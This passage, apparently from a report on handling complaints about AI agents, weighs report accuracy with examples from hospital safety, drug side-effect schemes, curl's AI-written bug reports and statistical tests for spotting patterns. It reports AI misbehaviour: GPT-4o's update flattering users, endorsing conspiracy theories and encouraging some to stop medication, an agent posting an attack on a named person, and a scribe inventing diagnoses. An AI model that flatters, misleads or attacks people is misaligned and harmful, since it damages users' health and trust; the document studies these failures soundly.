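A report is accurate if the event happened as described. Its severity is how much harm the event did or could have done, and its novelty is whether it tells the receiver anything new. A report can rate high on one of these and low on another. Patients who complain about noise at night are usually accurate, but the harm is rarely severe. A call about a patient may be accurate and describe something severe, but it tells the hospital little new if the patient's early warning score has already led to a doctor being called. A passenger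 who blames a hacker for a lost seat is wrong about the cause, but is still reporting a real failure.

### Why a report can be worth checking when most are wrong

Suppose the agent takes a million actions and 1 in 10,000 fails, which makes 100 failures. People report 10 percent of the failures, or 10. They also mistakenly report 0.01 percent of the 999,900 sound actions, or about 100. The company therefore receives about 110 reports, and 10 of them are right. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of new evidence, puts the same calculation in one line:

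P(failure, given a report) = (0.0001 × 0.1) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.1 + 0.9999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09

A report is informative even though ten out of eleven reports are mistaken. People are 1,000 times as likely to report a failed action as a sound one, so a report raises the probability that the action failed from 0.01 percent to about 9 percent.

A 9 percent chance that a report is right is enough to justify checking it, but not enough to assume it's true. If each check takes ten minutes, staff find one failure for every 110 minutes of work, which is worthwhile if the failure would leave someone stranded. But if the company gave every caller a refund, or switched off the agent after every call, it would be acting on a mistaken report ten times out of eleven. It could reasonably ask the airline to hold your seat while it checks, since that does little harm if you turn out to be wrong.

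These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how often people report sound actions.

| Sound actions reported by mistake | False reports per million actions | Chance that a report is right | Reports to check per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | About 10 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 9% | 11 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1% | 101 |

Even the last row can justify a check if the possible harm is serious enough. A 1 percent chance that an agent is sending patients the wrong doses deserves attention before a 50 percent chance that it has misspelled somebody's name.

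### Whether the other Martha's Rule calls were false alarms

NHS England reports, for each type of caller, the share of Martha's Rule calls up to March 2026 that hospitals judged to be about acute deterioration.

| Caller | Calls | About acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |

Staff are trained to recognise deterioration and can read the chart, so their higher share is unsurprising. But families and patients call so much more often that a hospital listening only to staff, its most reliable callers, would miss nearly three-quarters of the calls the scheme exists to receive.

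The other 71 percent of family calls weren't necessarily false alarms. Across all callers, more than a third of the calls that weren't about acute deterioration raised some other clinical concern, including 494 about a problem or delay with medication and 392 about late investigations. If these count as relevant along with the calls about deterioration, 57 percent of all calls were relevant. The published figures don't show how many of the clinical concerns were justified, so 57 percent isn't an accuracy rate either.

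A similar number of calls were about communication. Many of these callers were probably right that nobody had explained the plan, and a muddled discharge can do real harm, but they had reached the wrong team. A misdirected call takes as much of the urgent reviewer's time as a mistaken one, but the remedy is to give the caller another number to ring, since the caller has no reason to be more careful next time.

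The share also varies between hospitals. Imperial College Health Partners' *Embedding Martha's Rule at LNWUH* reports that one London trust received more than 250 calls in 2025. Of these, 74 percent were non-clinical, and only 18.75 percent of the clinical calls involved true deterioration. That is about one call in twenty, compared with one in three nationally. Some of the gap may be due to labelling. The trust probably counted communication problems as non-clinical too, since hospitals nationally class far fewer calls that way.

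### Checking patients' accounts against hospital records

Incident reports are easier to check than urgent calls because researchers have time to compare them with other records. In a Massachusetts study of 998 adults who had been in hospital, physicians looked for adverse events, or harm caused by care, in interviews with the patients and in their medical records. They found at least one adverse event for 23 percent of patients from the interviews and for 11 percent from the records. The patients identified from the two sources often differed, with agreement of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

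The records contained 11 serious and preventable events, and the interviews added 21 that the records didn't mention. In nine of the 21, the symptoms began after the patient went home, where hospital staff were unlikely to see them. But the interviews took place 6 to 12 months after discharge, so some patients will have misremembered. The sickest patients could not take part.

Physicians don't accept every adverse event that patients report. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study of more than 2,000 people recently discharged from Massachusetts hospitals. Reviewers agreed that more than 70 percent of the events patients reported were true adverse events. In some of the other cases, patients may have blamed the treatment for symptoms of their illness. In *Adverse events during hospitalization*, another survey of patients, physicians considered 57 percent of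 the adverse events significant and a further 18 percent serious or life-threatening.

O'Hara, Reynolds and colleagues (2018), in *What can patients tell us about the quality and safety*, asked 2,471 patients at their bedsides on 33 hospital wards in the north of England whether anything about their care had concerned them. Of these, 579 described 1,155 concerns. Clinicians judged 406 of the concerns (35 percent) to be patient safety incidents, which the health service defines as unintended or unexpected events that harmed a patient or could have.

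Clinicians accepted 83 percent of reports about medication, 22 percent of those about communication and 6 percent of those about the ward environment. One accepted report came from a patient who had stopped a nurse from giving him a second dose of a blood thinner on the same day. Nearly all of the 406 incidents were minor, and only one had done major harm.

The clinicians worked only from what patients had told them and didn't check the medical notes, so they judged whether an account, if true, met the definition. The 35 percent is therefore not an accuracy rate. The definition leaves out some useful warnings. A partially sighted man feared he would be left behind in a fire, because his bed had side bars up and nobody had explained the procedure. Clinicians did not class this as an incident, presumably because nothing had happened yet.

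Patients can report incidents that a hospital has not recorded elsewhere. In *Patient-reported safety incidents as a new source of patient safety data* (2018), Armitage, Moore and Reynolds searched one hospital's other records for 68 incidents that patients had reported. They found eight in the case notes, five in staff incident reports and two in the records of the hospital's advice service, so at least 53 were in none of the three. At six Japanese hospitals, staff reporting systems had picked up only 17.1 percent of the unsafe events that inpatients described, according to *Patients' identification and reporting of unsafe events at six hospitals in Japan* (2012). Patients who hadn't told staff often assumed that staff could easily see the problem.

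When patients and staff report the same event, they often disagree about how bad it was and who caused it. Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Getting the whole story*, searched five years of records at a large London hospital and found 446 events that appeared in both a patient's complaint and a staff report. In 60 percent of them, patients described more harm than staff did. In 78 cases the complaint described death or lasting harm, and staff had recorded more than two-thirds of those as a near miss, no harm or low harm.

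Patients and staff gave conflicting explanations in 46 percent of the events. After one fall, for example, staff wrote that the patient kept getting out of bed, while the patient wrote that a nurse had refused to help him to the toilet. Van Dael and colleagues did not try to decide who was right. Patients may blame staff for an unavoidable complication, and staff have reasons to play down their own errors. But the two sides agreed on the broad kind of problem 88 percent of the time, so a patient's account seems to be a better guide to what went wrong than to why.

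### Patients' reports of side effects

The Yellow Card Scheme, run by Britain's medicines regulator, allows a larger comparison because patients and professionals report to the same place. It has accepted reports of suspected side effects from health professionals since 1964 and from patients since October 2005. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) compared 5,180 reports from patients with 20,949 from professionals over the following two years.

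The regulator classified at least one reaction as serious in 58.3 percent of patients' reports and 58.8 percent of professionals' reports. Professionals more often described a reaction as life-threatening (11.1 percent against 6.2 percent) or fatal (2.6 percent against 0.7 percent), presumably because dying patients rarely file reports. Only 4,340 of the roughly 41,000 combinations of drug and reaction appeared in reports from both groups.

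Patients also listed more reactions per report than professionals did, and 16.1 percent of patients named more than one suspect drug, compared with 9 percent of professionals. Patients took a median of 104 days to report, compared with 28 for professionals, although most patients' reports lacked the dates needed to calculate this.

The researchers assessed a sample of individual reports and rated most as showing only a "possible" link between drug and reaction, whether doctors or patients had sent them. Patients also included details that help to test a link. In 61 percent of 230 sampled patient reports, the patient said that the reaction came after taking the drug. In 26 percent, the patient said that it eased after stopping the drug, and in 7 percent that it returned after restarting, which is much harder to dismiss as coincidence.

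### Complaints and hospital death rates

Reader and Gillespie (2020), in *Stakeholders in safety*, compared complaints with deaths, which hospitals can't easily overlook. Two trained coders marked every problem in 2,017 complaints from 59 hospital trusts. Clinical problems, such as a missed diagnosis, scored from 1 to 3 for severity, and other problems, such as parking, scored 0. The researchers then compared each trust's complaints with its ratio of actual to expected deaths.

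The death ratio did not correlate with the number of complaints per admission, the negativity of their wording, or patients' ratings of their care in the national survey. It correlated weakly with average clinical severity, with a rank correlation of 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. Staff surveys and incident reports, with an allowance for hospital size, explained about 3 percent of the variation in death ratios between trusts. Adding the patients' surveys and complaints raised this to about 18 percent.

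This evidence is only suggestive. Reader and Gillespie asked 137 trusts for complaints, and those that supplied them may be unusual. They also tested four measures from patients. If four independent measures were all unrelated to deaths, there would still be about a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one passing the usual statistical test. But the link with severity became stronger once the analysis accounted for what staff had reported.

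The result is based on averages of about 34 complaints per trust, so it can't show that any particular letter is accurate. But it suggests that when you read one, the nature of the problem matters more than how angry the writer is.

### Why reports about AI agents are harder to judge

Nobody seems to have checked affected people's reports about AI agents in the same way. These reports may be less reliable about causes than patients' reports, because a patient usually knows which drug they took or which nurse came. A traveller at the check-in desk can't tell whether an agent cancelled their booking, a clerk did, or the airline sold too many seats.

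Affected people can't see an agent's instructions. When the agent MJ Rathbun published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, the post would have looked the same whether the operator had ordered it, hidden text on a web page had prompted it, or the agent had written it unasked. The operator later denied ordering it, but Shambaugh had no way to check.

Patients have a milder version of this problem. *Analysis of applying a patient safety taxonomy* examined 148 incidents that patients reported during the COVID-19 pandemic. About half involved either hazards in the patients' surroundings, such as a lack of social distancing, or difficulty getting care. A member of the study's expert group pointed out that patients can see what the people in front of them are doing but may not see that a referral has gone missing.

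An operator should therefore treat a report mainly as evidence that something happened to the person, and use its own logs to find out why. It should not reject your call just because you blamed the airline's website for the agent's mistake.

Some false reports are honest mistakes, such as when a passenger forgets they asked their partner to cancel. Others are lies. Someone who regrets cancelling a non-refundable ticket could blame the agent, and a competitor could invent complaints to get the agent suspended. Dishonest reports can be more damaging because their number doesn't depend on how many actions the agent takes. If somebody adds 1,000 invented reports to the 110 in the earlier example, the chance that a given report is right falls from 9 percent to 0.9 percent, and staff have to check 111 reports to find each failure.

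### What happened when false reports became cheap

Many open-source software projects receive reports of security flaws from strangers, and some have paid a reward, called a bug bounty, for each valid one. Language models now let people write a convincing report in minutes without understanding the software.

One of the best-documented cases of fabricated AI vulnerability reports is curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, examines one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session offered as proof was invented. In earlier slides, Stenberg estimated that 30 to 70 percent of submissions were of this kind, but noted that the exact rate was hard to assess. In January 2026 the project received seven submissions within sixteen hours, according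 to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*.

The project ended its bounty at the end of that month. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it explained that rewards had given people too strong an incentive to make up problems. But Stenberg noted in his earlier slides that many reporters believed they had found a real flaw, because they couldn't tell when the AI was wrong.

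Report quality then recovered. By April, invented reports were no longer a problem for curl, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog. The project was confirming 15 to 16 percent of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common, even though almost every reporter now used AI. The project had dropped the reward and changed how it received reports, and AI tools were getting better at finding bugs, so it's hard to tell which change helped most.

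The volume of reports reached about double the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years. By October, Stenberg was describing reports that were well written and technically correct but often wrong about whether a bug threatened security. Several people would run the same tools and report the same thing. Each report took hours or days to assess, and the better ones took longer, so a plausible false report wasted more time than an obviously false one.

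Other projects have not recovered. Google stopped accepting vulnerability reports for its open-source products after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (TechSpot, 2026) points out that capable researchers also lose their rewards. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which the largest projects were hit hardest and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern.

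A reporting line for people harmed by AI agents would be less exposed to mass reporting than a bug bounty in one respect. Anyone can search public code for flaws and send in a hundred reports, whereas most affected people have only one event to report, and the operator can check whether it happened. But people could use agents to write false complaints just as easily as false bug reports, and an automatic refund for every complaint would give them a reason to, as a bounty does. An operator can reduce that incentive by paying compensation only after checking the facts, while still acting quickly to prevent further harm.

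### Filters and the people they shut out

Every way of keeping out false reports also keeps out some true ones. A reporting system should make false reports harder to send without making true ones much harder to send.

Structured questions are a mild filter. O'Hara and colleagues asked patients what happened, why they saw it as a safety concern, and what could stop it happening again. A travel company could ask what you had booked, what happened to it, whether you had asked for the change, and what you will lose if nobody acts today. It shouldn't ask which model the agent runs on, because you can't know. It also shouldn't rely on your own rating of urgency. LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, quotes Stenberg as explaining that every report arrived marked "critical" because people hoped for a reward.

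Written forms favour some people over others. Among patients who used the Yellow Card Scheme, 48 percent of those who reported online had a degree, compared with 28 percent of those who reported by post, and the online group was typically 11 years younger. A phone line would help people who struggle with forms, and telephone reporting worked well when Avery and colleagues tested it with 40 members of the public. It costs more because somebody has to take down each report. Even when O'Hara and colleagues sent researchers to patients' bedsides, they excluded people who spoke neither English nor Urdu.

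Asking for evidence works only if the evidence is hard to fake. The curl reports show that a model can generate a fake technical log, and it can generate a fake screenshot too. A booking reference is better because the company can compare it with its own records. It is also less likely than a name to match the wrong record. When Van Dael and colleagues first linked complaints to staff reports, 107 of 909 links were wrong, in some cases because two patients had the same name. But someone waiting for a message that never arrived has nothing to attach, and neither does a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot. For them, a time and place should be enough to start a check.

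Identity checks are harsher, and weak ones do little. Stenberg found that people he banned could open a new account the next day. He also required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Demanding a passport would deter more abuse, but also tenants who are afraid of their landlords and migrants without papers. An operator usually needs to know only that the caller is connected to the event, which it could confirm by sending a code to the phone number on the booking. A relative calling for someone who can't get to their phone would need another way to show the connection.

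Anonymous reports can still be useful. In *Online patient feedback as a safety valve*, Gillespie and Reader (2022) analysed 146,685 online comments about English hospital trusts. People can leave such comments anonymously. Trusts whose comments described more safety incidents tended to have higher death rates. In 89 percent of the incidents, the writer described a problem that had gone unnoticed.

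The same study tested automated triage, in which software sorts reports before a person reads them. The program found 98 percent of the comments that described a safety incident, and 69 percent of the comments it flagged described one. If a filter kept 98 percent of the true reports in the travel company example and removed 90 percent of the false ones, about half the remaining reports would be true, instead of one in eleven.

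The second figure is harder to achieve. Gillespie and Reader's program recognised descriptions of incidents but did not check whether the incidents had happened, and a model can write a convincing description of something that never did. A frightened person writing in their second language may describe a real failure badly and have their report ranked near the bottom. Software that compares reports with the operator's records would be harder to fool, but it would reject accurate reports when the records are wrong. Triage is therefore safer for deciding which reports to read first than for deciding which to discard. Staff should also read a random sample of the lowest-ranked reports to find out how many real failures the software is missing and who reported them.

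## How many reports together reveal a pattern

A passenger who loses a seat because of an agent's mistake can't tell whether it happened once or happens every day, and the person who takes the call may not know either. Somebody who compared fifty such calls could find out, so reports that contain little information individually may still satisfy premise 4 together.

Dai and colleagues define aggregated individual reporting, their scheme for pooling reports about AI, in terms of three parties. The evaluated system is the one product or model that every report is about. The affected population is everyone entitled to report on it, and the administrator is the organisation that collects and pools the reports. In the booking case, these could be the travel company's agent, everyone whose reservation it can change, and an aviation regulator.

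Who runs the reporting system affects what can be learned from the reports and done about them. A developer knows when it changed the agent and can fix it, but can also ignore or hide bad results. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure, but may know little beyond what the reports contain. A hospital that buys an AI product falls in between, since it can't rewrite the software but can restrict how staff use it.

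Under the scheme, some patterns in the pooled reports, such as a sudden rise in unwanted cancellations, should also lead the administrator to take a specific action. Many existing systems don't link pooled findings to action in this way. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Researchers have found troubling patterns by pooling those complaints, but the process is designed to settle them one at a time. By contrast, VAERS, the US reporting system for health problems after vaccination, exists largely to find side effects that people report unusually often. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no scheme like theirs in mainstream use for AI.

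### The GPT-4o update

Dai and colleagues open with a case in which users pooled their complaints without anyone organising it. In late April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, without announcing it. Users soon complained online that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. It encouraged some people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. So many people posted about the same behaviour that OpenAI noticed and withdrew the update about a week after releasing it.

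OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a slightly shorter timeline. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's checks before the release had missed the problem. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead with the release. It had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the flattery worse because people tend to reward agreeable answers. So OpenAI already had pooled feedback from a great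 many people, but it was misleading. The ratings showed whether people liked an answer but not what was wrong with it, which the complaints described.

It is hard to say how much the public complaints contributed to the update's withdrawal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanks everyone who spoke up, but it was also watching internal data that weekend and might have withdrawn the update anyway.

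Dai and colleagues warn that social media reveals only problems that spread easily. The flattery spread easily because it affected nearly all users, anyone could reproduce it, and the screenshots were funny or alarming. A fault that affects few people or takes weeks to develop does not spread as easily. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises, including "spiritual delusions", that had built up over weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. Their accounts led to long articles in the national press, but OpenAI did not respond as quickly as it had to the flattery. Restoring an old version could not have solved that problem. Dai and colleagues also suspect that individual stories are less persuasive evidence of a general fault than many similar posts.

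Counting reports over time may still reveal slower changes. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. The study's software sorted posts by subject and tested each day whether a chosen subject had become more common. When run on the old posts in order, it would have raised an alert on 29 October 2024 about people using ChatGPT for therapy, roughly six months before the update that made ChatGPT more flattering.

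That result benefits from hindsight, since the researchers knew that therapy was worth watching. When they used the subject categories their software had produced in March 2023, they got no alert. Many of the posts also praised ChatGPT, so an alert would have shown a change in use that deserved investigation, not a failure.

Posts also don't show how common something is. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30 percent of the complaints that the researchers examined from the following week involved emotional support or attachment. An earlier usage study that they cite found that only about 2 percent of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or emotional matters. People post about what matters to them, and Reddit's users are younger, better educated and more often male than the public.

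### Comparing one agent with the others

Drug regulators have long had to find patterns in voluntary reports. One of their standard tools, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular problem with the share for all other drugs. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) explains the ratio in detail.

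The same calculation works for AI agents if one database covers several of them. Suppose it contains these reports:

| | Unwanted cancellations | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The travel company's agent | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All other agents | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The ratio is

(20 ÷ 100) ÷ (50 ÷ 1,000) = 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4.

Unwanted cancellations therefore account for 20 of this agent's 100 reports, four times their share of the other agents' reports. At the other agents' rate, about 5 of the 100 would have concerned cancellations.

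Drug researchers commonly look for a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square value of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from what you would expect if the agent and the problem were unrelated. Here it is about 32, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Passing these thresholds is a reason to read the reports, but it doesn't prove that the drug or the agent caused the problem. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the method as a first screen that produces false alarms, and criticise the many published studies that treat its results as measures of risk.

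The ratio is popular partly because it can be calculated without knowing how many people use each product, but this also makes it easy to misread. Suppose the travel company's agent handled a million bookings and the others handled 500,000 between them. Its 20 cancellation reports would then be a rate of 20 per million bookings, compared with 100 per million for the others. By that measure the company's agent would be the safer choice, even with a ratio of 4. Its ratio might be high only because it causes so few other problems.

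The opposite can happen too. If another agent's cancellations caused a scandal and brought in 200 more reports, cancellations would make up 250 of the other agents' 1,200 reports, or about 21 percent. The travel company's ratio would fall from 4 to just below 1, even though its agent hadn't improved.

### Publicity and organised campaigns

Publicity can multiply reports about a product that has barely changed. In 2007, the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the inactive ingredients in the tablets it sold in New Zealand. The active ingredient stayed the same, but reports of side effects went from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months, according to the review *The Nocebo Effect*. The review attributes the increase at least partly to patients' expectations of harm.

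France had a similar experience in 2017 with a new formula of Levothyrox, another thyroid medicine. Patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects amid heavy media coverage. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* puts this at 42 percent of all adverse effects collected in France that year, and cites researchers who found no pharmacological explanation.

But a regulator that dismissed every such surge could miss real harm. When Israel received a new version of Eltroxin in 2011, health professionals began hearing from patients with symptoms of too much or too little thyroid hormone. The professionals did not know that the formula had changed, so they had no reason to blame it. After investigating, the health ministry told the company to warn patients and doctors that the switch required close monitoring. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* adds that similar changes in Denmark and New Zealand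 had already led to hundreds of reports, and that Israel could have prepared if the company had passed this information on properly.

A surge in reports is therefore a reason to look for evidence that publicity can't create. The Israeli doctors could test patients' hormone levels, and a travel company can check whether people who say they lost their seats really did. It can also check when the cancellations happened. If news coverage merely prompts people to report old cancellations, reports will rise after the story, but the cancellations will be spread over earlier months.

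Organised campaigns are harder to handle because somebody is trying to produce a false pattern. Dai and colleagues give the example of review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product with hostile reviews. When there are few reports, even a small campaign could work. Suppose an ordinary agent has 100 reports, five of them about cancellations, so its ratio is 1. If a competitor adds six invented cancellation reports, the ratio rises to about 2.1 and chi-square to about 4.3, enough to pass all three usual thresholds.

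A company could also hide a real pattern by filing trivial complaints about its own agent. If the travel company filed just over 100 of them, cancellations would make up less than 10 percent of the reports about its agent, and the ratio would fall below 2.

The best protection against false and duplicate reports is to count only verified events, and to count each booking once however many people complain about it. An outside administrator may need the airline's help to do this. If the administrator can't check every report, it can check a random sample and estimate how many of the rest are real.

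### Finding a group that is harmed more often

An agent can treat one group badly even when its total number of complaints is ordinary. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test to detect this while reports are still arriving. The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who deals with the system.

Suppose people with a few very common surnames hold 5 percent of the bookings that the travel company's agent handles. If they also send about 5 percent of the reports, their share is not unusual. The administrator chooses a multiple that would be worrying, such as 2, and tests whether the group's underlying share of reports is more than 2 × 5 = 10 percent.

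Ordinary statistical tests assume that you look at the data once. Someone who checks again after every report will have many chances to mistake a lucky run for a pattern. One version of the new test avoids this with an imaginary bet. The software starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the next report will come from the group. At the largest stake the method allows, it multiplies its money by 1.9 if the report does come from the group and by 0.9 if it doesn't. If the group's underlying share is exactly 10 percent, the average multiplier is

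0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1,

so the bet makes no money on average. At a lower share it loses money. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the group's share is above 10 percent.

If the bet doesn't make money on average, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how many reports arrive (a mathematical result called Ville's inequality). The administrator can therefore raise an alarm when the fortune reaches 100. If it tests ten groups this way, the chance of ever raising a false alarm about any of them is at most 10 × 1/100, or 10 percent.

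If people with the common surnames sent 30 percent of the reports, the fortune would typically reach 100 after about 40 reports. The real method would take somewhat longer because it starts with a small stake and adjusts it as reports come in.

This guarantee covers only who sends reports, so to conclude that a group suffers more harm, the administrator must also assume something about how readily people report. Suppose no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports for each harm. A group that sends at least twice its expected share of reports must then suffer at least 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 times the average rate of harm.

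If that assumption is wrong, the test can flag the wrong group. In the earlier example of 1,000 people affected by a failure, the confident half sent 94 percent of the reports. That is nearly twice its share of the population, so a test with a threshold of 1.5 times a group's share would flag the confident half even though both halves had suffered equally. If the quieter half had suffered five times as many failures, it would still have sent less than a quarter of the reports, and the test would not have flagged it.

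Dai and colleagues tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed in the reports in the order they had arrived in 2021. The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were at greatest risk.

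Real users might not have been as quick, because the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. Doctors' published case reports could have suggested it in early 2021, though. Many VAERS reports also come from health professionals and manufacturers, who must report certain events.

The second test used American mortgage decisions from 2019, in which earlier research had found racial disparities. No applicants had reported anything, so the researchers simulated complaints from applicants the lenders had refused. They looked for groups in which people with healthy finances were refused unusually often. With 115 groups, many of them small, the test needed far more reports.

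| Data | Multiple of expected share | Reports before the betting test raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Myocarditis, men aged 18–29 | 2 | 61 |
| Myocarditis, men aged 18–29 | 3 | 80 |
| Mortgages, everyone refused complains | 1.2 | 519 on average |
| Mortgages, everyone refused complains | 1.8 | 9,977 on average |

The number of reports needed therefore depends mostly on how large the disparity is compared with the multiple being tested, but also on the size of the group. If two groups are over-represented by the same multiple, the test will generally flag the larger group first, so a small minority may wait longest.

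In one simulation, the applicants most likely to report a refusal were those with weak finances, whose refusals were more likely to be justified. A faster but less rigorous version of the test, set at 1.6 times, raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the group it flagged first had on average only 5 percent more wrongful-looking refusals than the population as a whole. The betting version took 1,688 reports, and the group it flagged had 71 percent more.

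The test may miss modest discrimination altogether. The screening agent described earlier rejects 50 percent of qualified applicants from one group and 60 percent from another. If the second group makes up a tenth of the qualified applicants and everyone who is rejected complains, that group will send 6 of every 51 complaints, or about 12 percent. This is 1.18 times its share of qualified applicants, so a test with a threshold of 1.2 would miss it. A lower threshold could detect the difference, but using one requires assuming that the two groups report almost equally readily.

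The groups don't have to be based on age, sex or race. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine to find one with a manufacturing defect. An operator could likewise compare versions of an agent to find an update that introduced a fault.

### Doctors' reports about an AI scribe

Reports on an AI product in everyday use are messier than these examples. An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that doctors at a large American hospital system typed into one such product between June 2024 and October 2025. The doctors used the scribe, but a wrong note might harm their patients.

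The doctors had used the scribe in 50,123 appointments and commented on 467 of them, or fewer than 1 in 100. The researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and used software to group the rest by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, was about medication, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and missing instructions for reducing a dose gradually. In other comments, doctors reported that the scribe had invented diagnoses or left out discussions of the risks of surgery.

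Together, these comments showed the hospital which parts of a note most needed checking. The hospital couldn't work out from them how often the scribe made mistakes, because 415 of the 470 doctors never commented. Some of those doctors may have had no problems, but others may have corrected the notes without telling anyone.

Many reports from one person can also look like a pattern. The second-largest group of comments, 67 of them, concerned sleep medicine and seems to have come mainly from one specialist who commented often. The scribe may have been no worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. The researchers limited each doctor to ten comments, but the sleep group still appeared. An administrator should therefore count how many different people report a problem as well as how many reports there are.

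Software that sorts reports by topic can also lose some of them. On its first run, the program assigned no topic to 148 of the 467 comments, although some of these clearly described safety problems. The results improved when the researchers removed the irrelevant comments and ran it again. A rare but dangerous error is especially easy to lose this way because few other reports resemble it.

### Why public incident databases can't give rates

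Dai and colleagues argue that neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD's AI monitor can describe how a particular system behaves, because both mainly collect news events and cover every kind of AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gathers news stories for its monitor from around the world.

One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns police in New Orleans using facial recognition software that the city had banned. The public should know about this misuse, but the entry doesn't show how often the software identified the wrong person. A change in the number of entries about facial recognition since last year would mostly reflect how often journalists had covered the subject.

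A newspaper would probably never report your lost seat or the next 50. If one did discover the surname fault, the database might record it as a single incident, whether it had affected 50 passengers or 5,000. To calculate a rate, an administrator needs to count each failure separately and know how many bookings the agent handled. The databases are better at showing what kinds of failure are possible, which can help an administrator decide what to look for in its own reports.

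### People harmed before the pattern appears

The strongest practical objection to pooling is that people have to suffer before there is anything to pool. If all the reports are genuine, the number harmed before an alarm is roughly

people harmed = reports needed ÷ uptake.

If an alarm takes 40 reports and 12.6 percent of affected people report, as in the earlier invented example, about 317 people will have suffered the failure by the time it goes off. Texting everyone whose booking the agent cancels would raise the reporting rate to 42 percent and cut that number to about 95. Getting more people to report can therefore protect people as effectively as improving the statistics. Lowering the threshold would also trigger the alarm sooner, but it would cause more false alarms.

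Even with delays, pooled reports can reveal a problem sooner than other methods. The European Medicines Agency tested this in *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) by applying the proportional reporting ratio to its past records of suspected side effects. According to PharmTech's *EMA database aids safety monitoring*, the method could have detected a problem earlier than routine monitoring in about 54 percent of cases involving a clinically important reaction. It offered no such advantage in the rest, so the agency recommended using both.

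Many failures can be confirmed without a statistical test. If an engineer checks your complaint and sees that the agent matched reservations by surname alone, one report is enough to justify fixing it. Other passengers would needlessly lose their seats if the engineer waited for 40. Pooling reports is most useful when no single case can reveal the fault, as with an unfair rejection, or when each report is too weak to justify an investigation.

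Once a pattern of reports has revealed a fault, the company can also search its log for earlier victims, including those who never complained. It could refund them and warn anyone whose flight hasn't left yet. A refund is little help to passengers who have already missed a wedding or a funeral, and only an urgent review at the time could have got them on the plane.

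## What institutions do with reports

A travel company can have fifty accurate reports about its booking agent, see the pattern in them and still not change the agent. Premise 5 is that the receiver acts, and affected people have less control over this than over anything else in the argument. Whether the premise holds depends on responsiveness, which has four steps that someone outside the company can observe.

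| Step | What counts | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Someone who can start an investigation has the report, and the reporter knows it | Time from report to acknowledgement, ignoring automatic replies |
| Investigate | Someone checks the report against evidence other than the record it disputes | Share of reports checked this way, and time to the first check |
| Act | The receiver corrects the case and, if the fault is general, the system | Share of confirmed failures corrected, and whether the same failure recurs |
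| Tell the reporter | The reporter learns the result and the reasons for it | Share of reporters who can say, when asked later, what happened |

A mistaken report needs no action once somebody has checked it, so a receiver that makes few changes isn't necessarily unresponsive. A high reply rate is even weaker evidence of how responsive it is. Suppose the travel company gets 1,000 reports and answers 950 within a day, but checks only 200, confirms 60 failures and corrects 15. It could truthfully advertise a 95 percent response rate while leaving three-quarters of the confirmed failures uncorrected.

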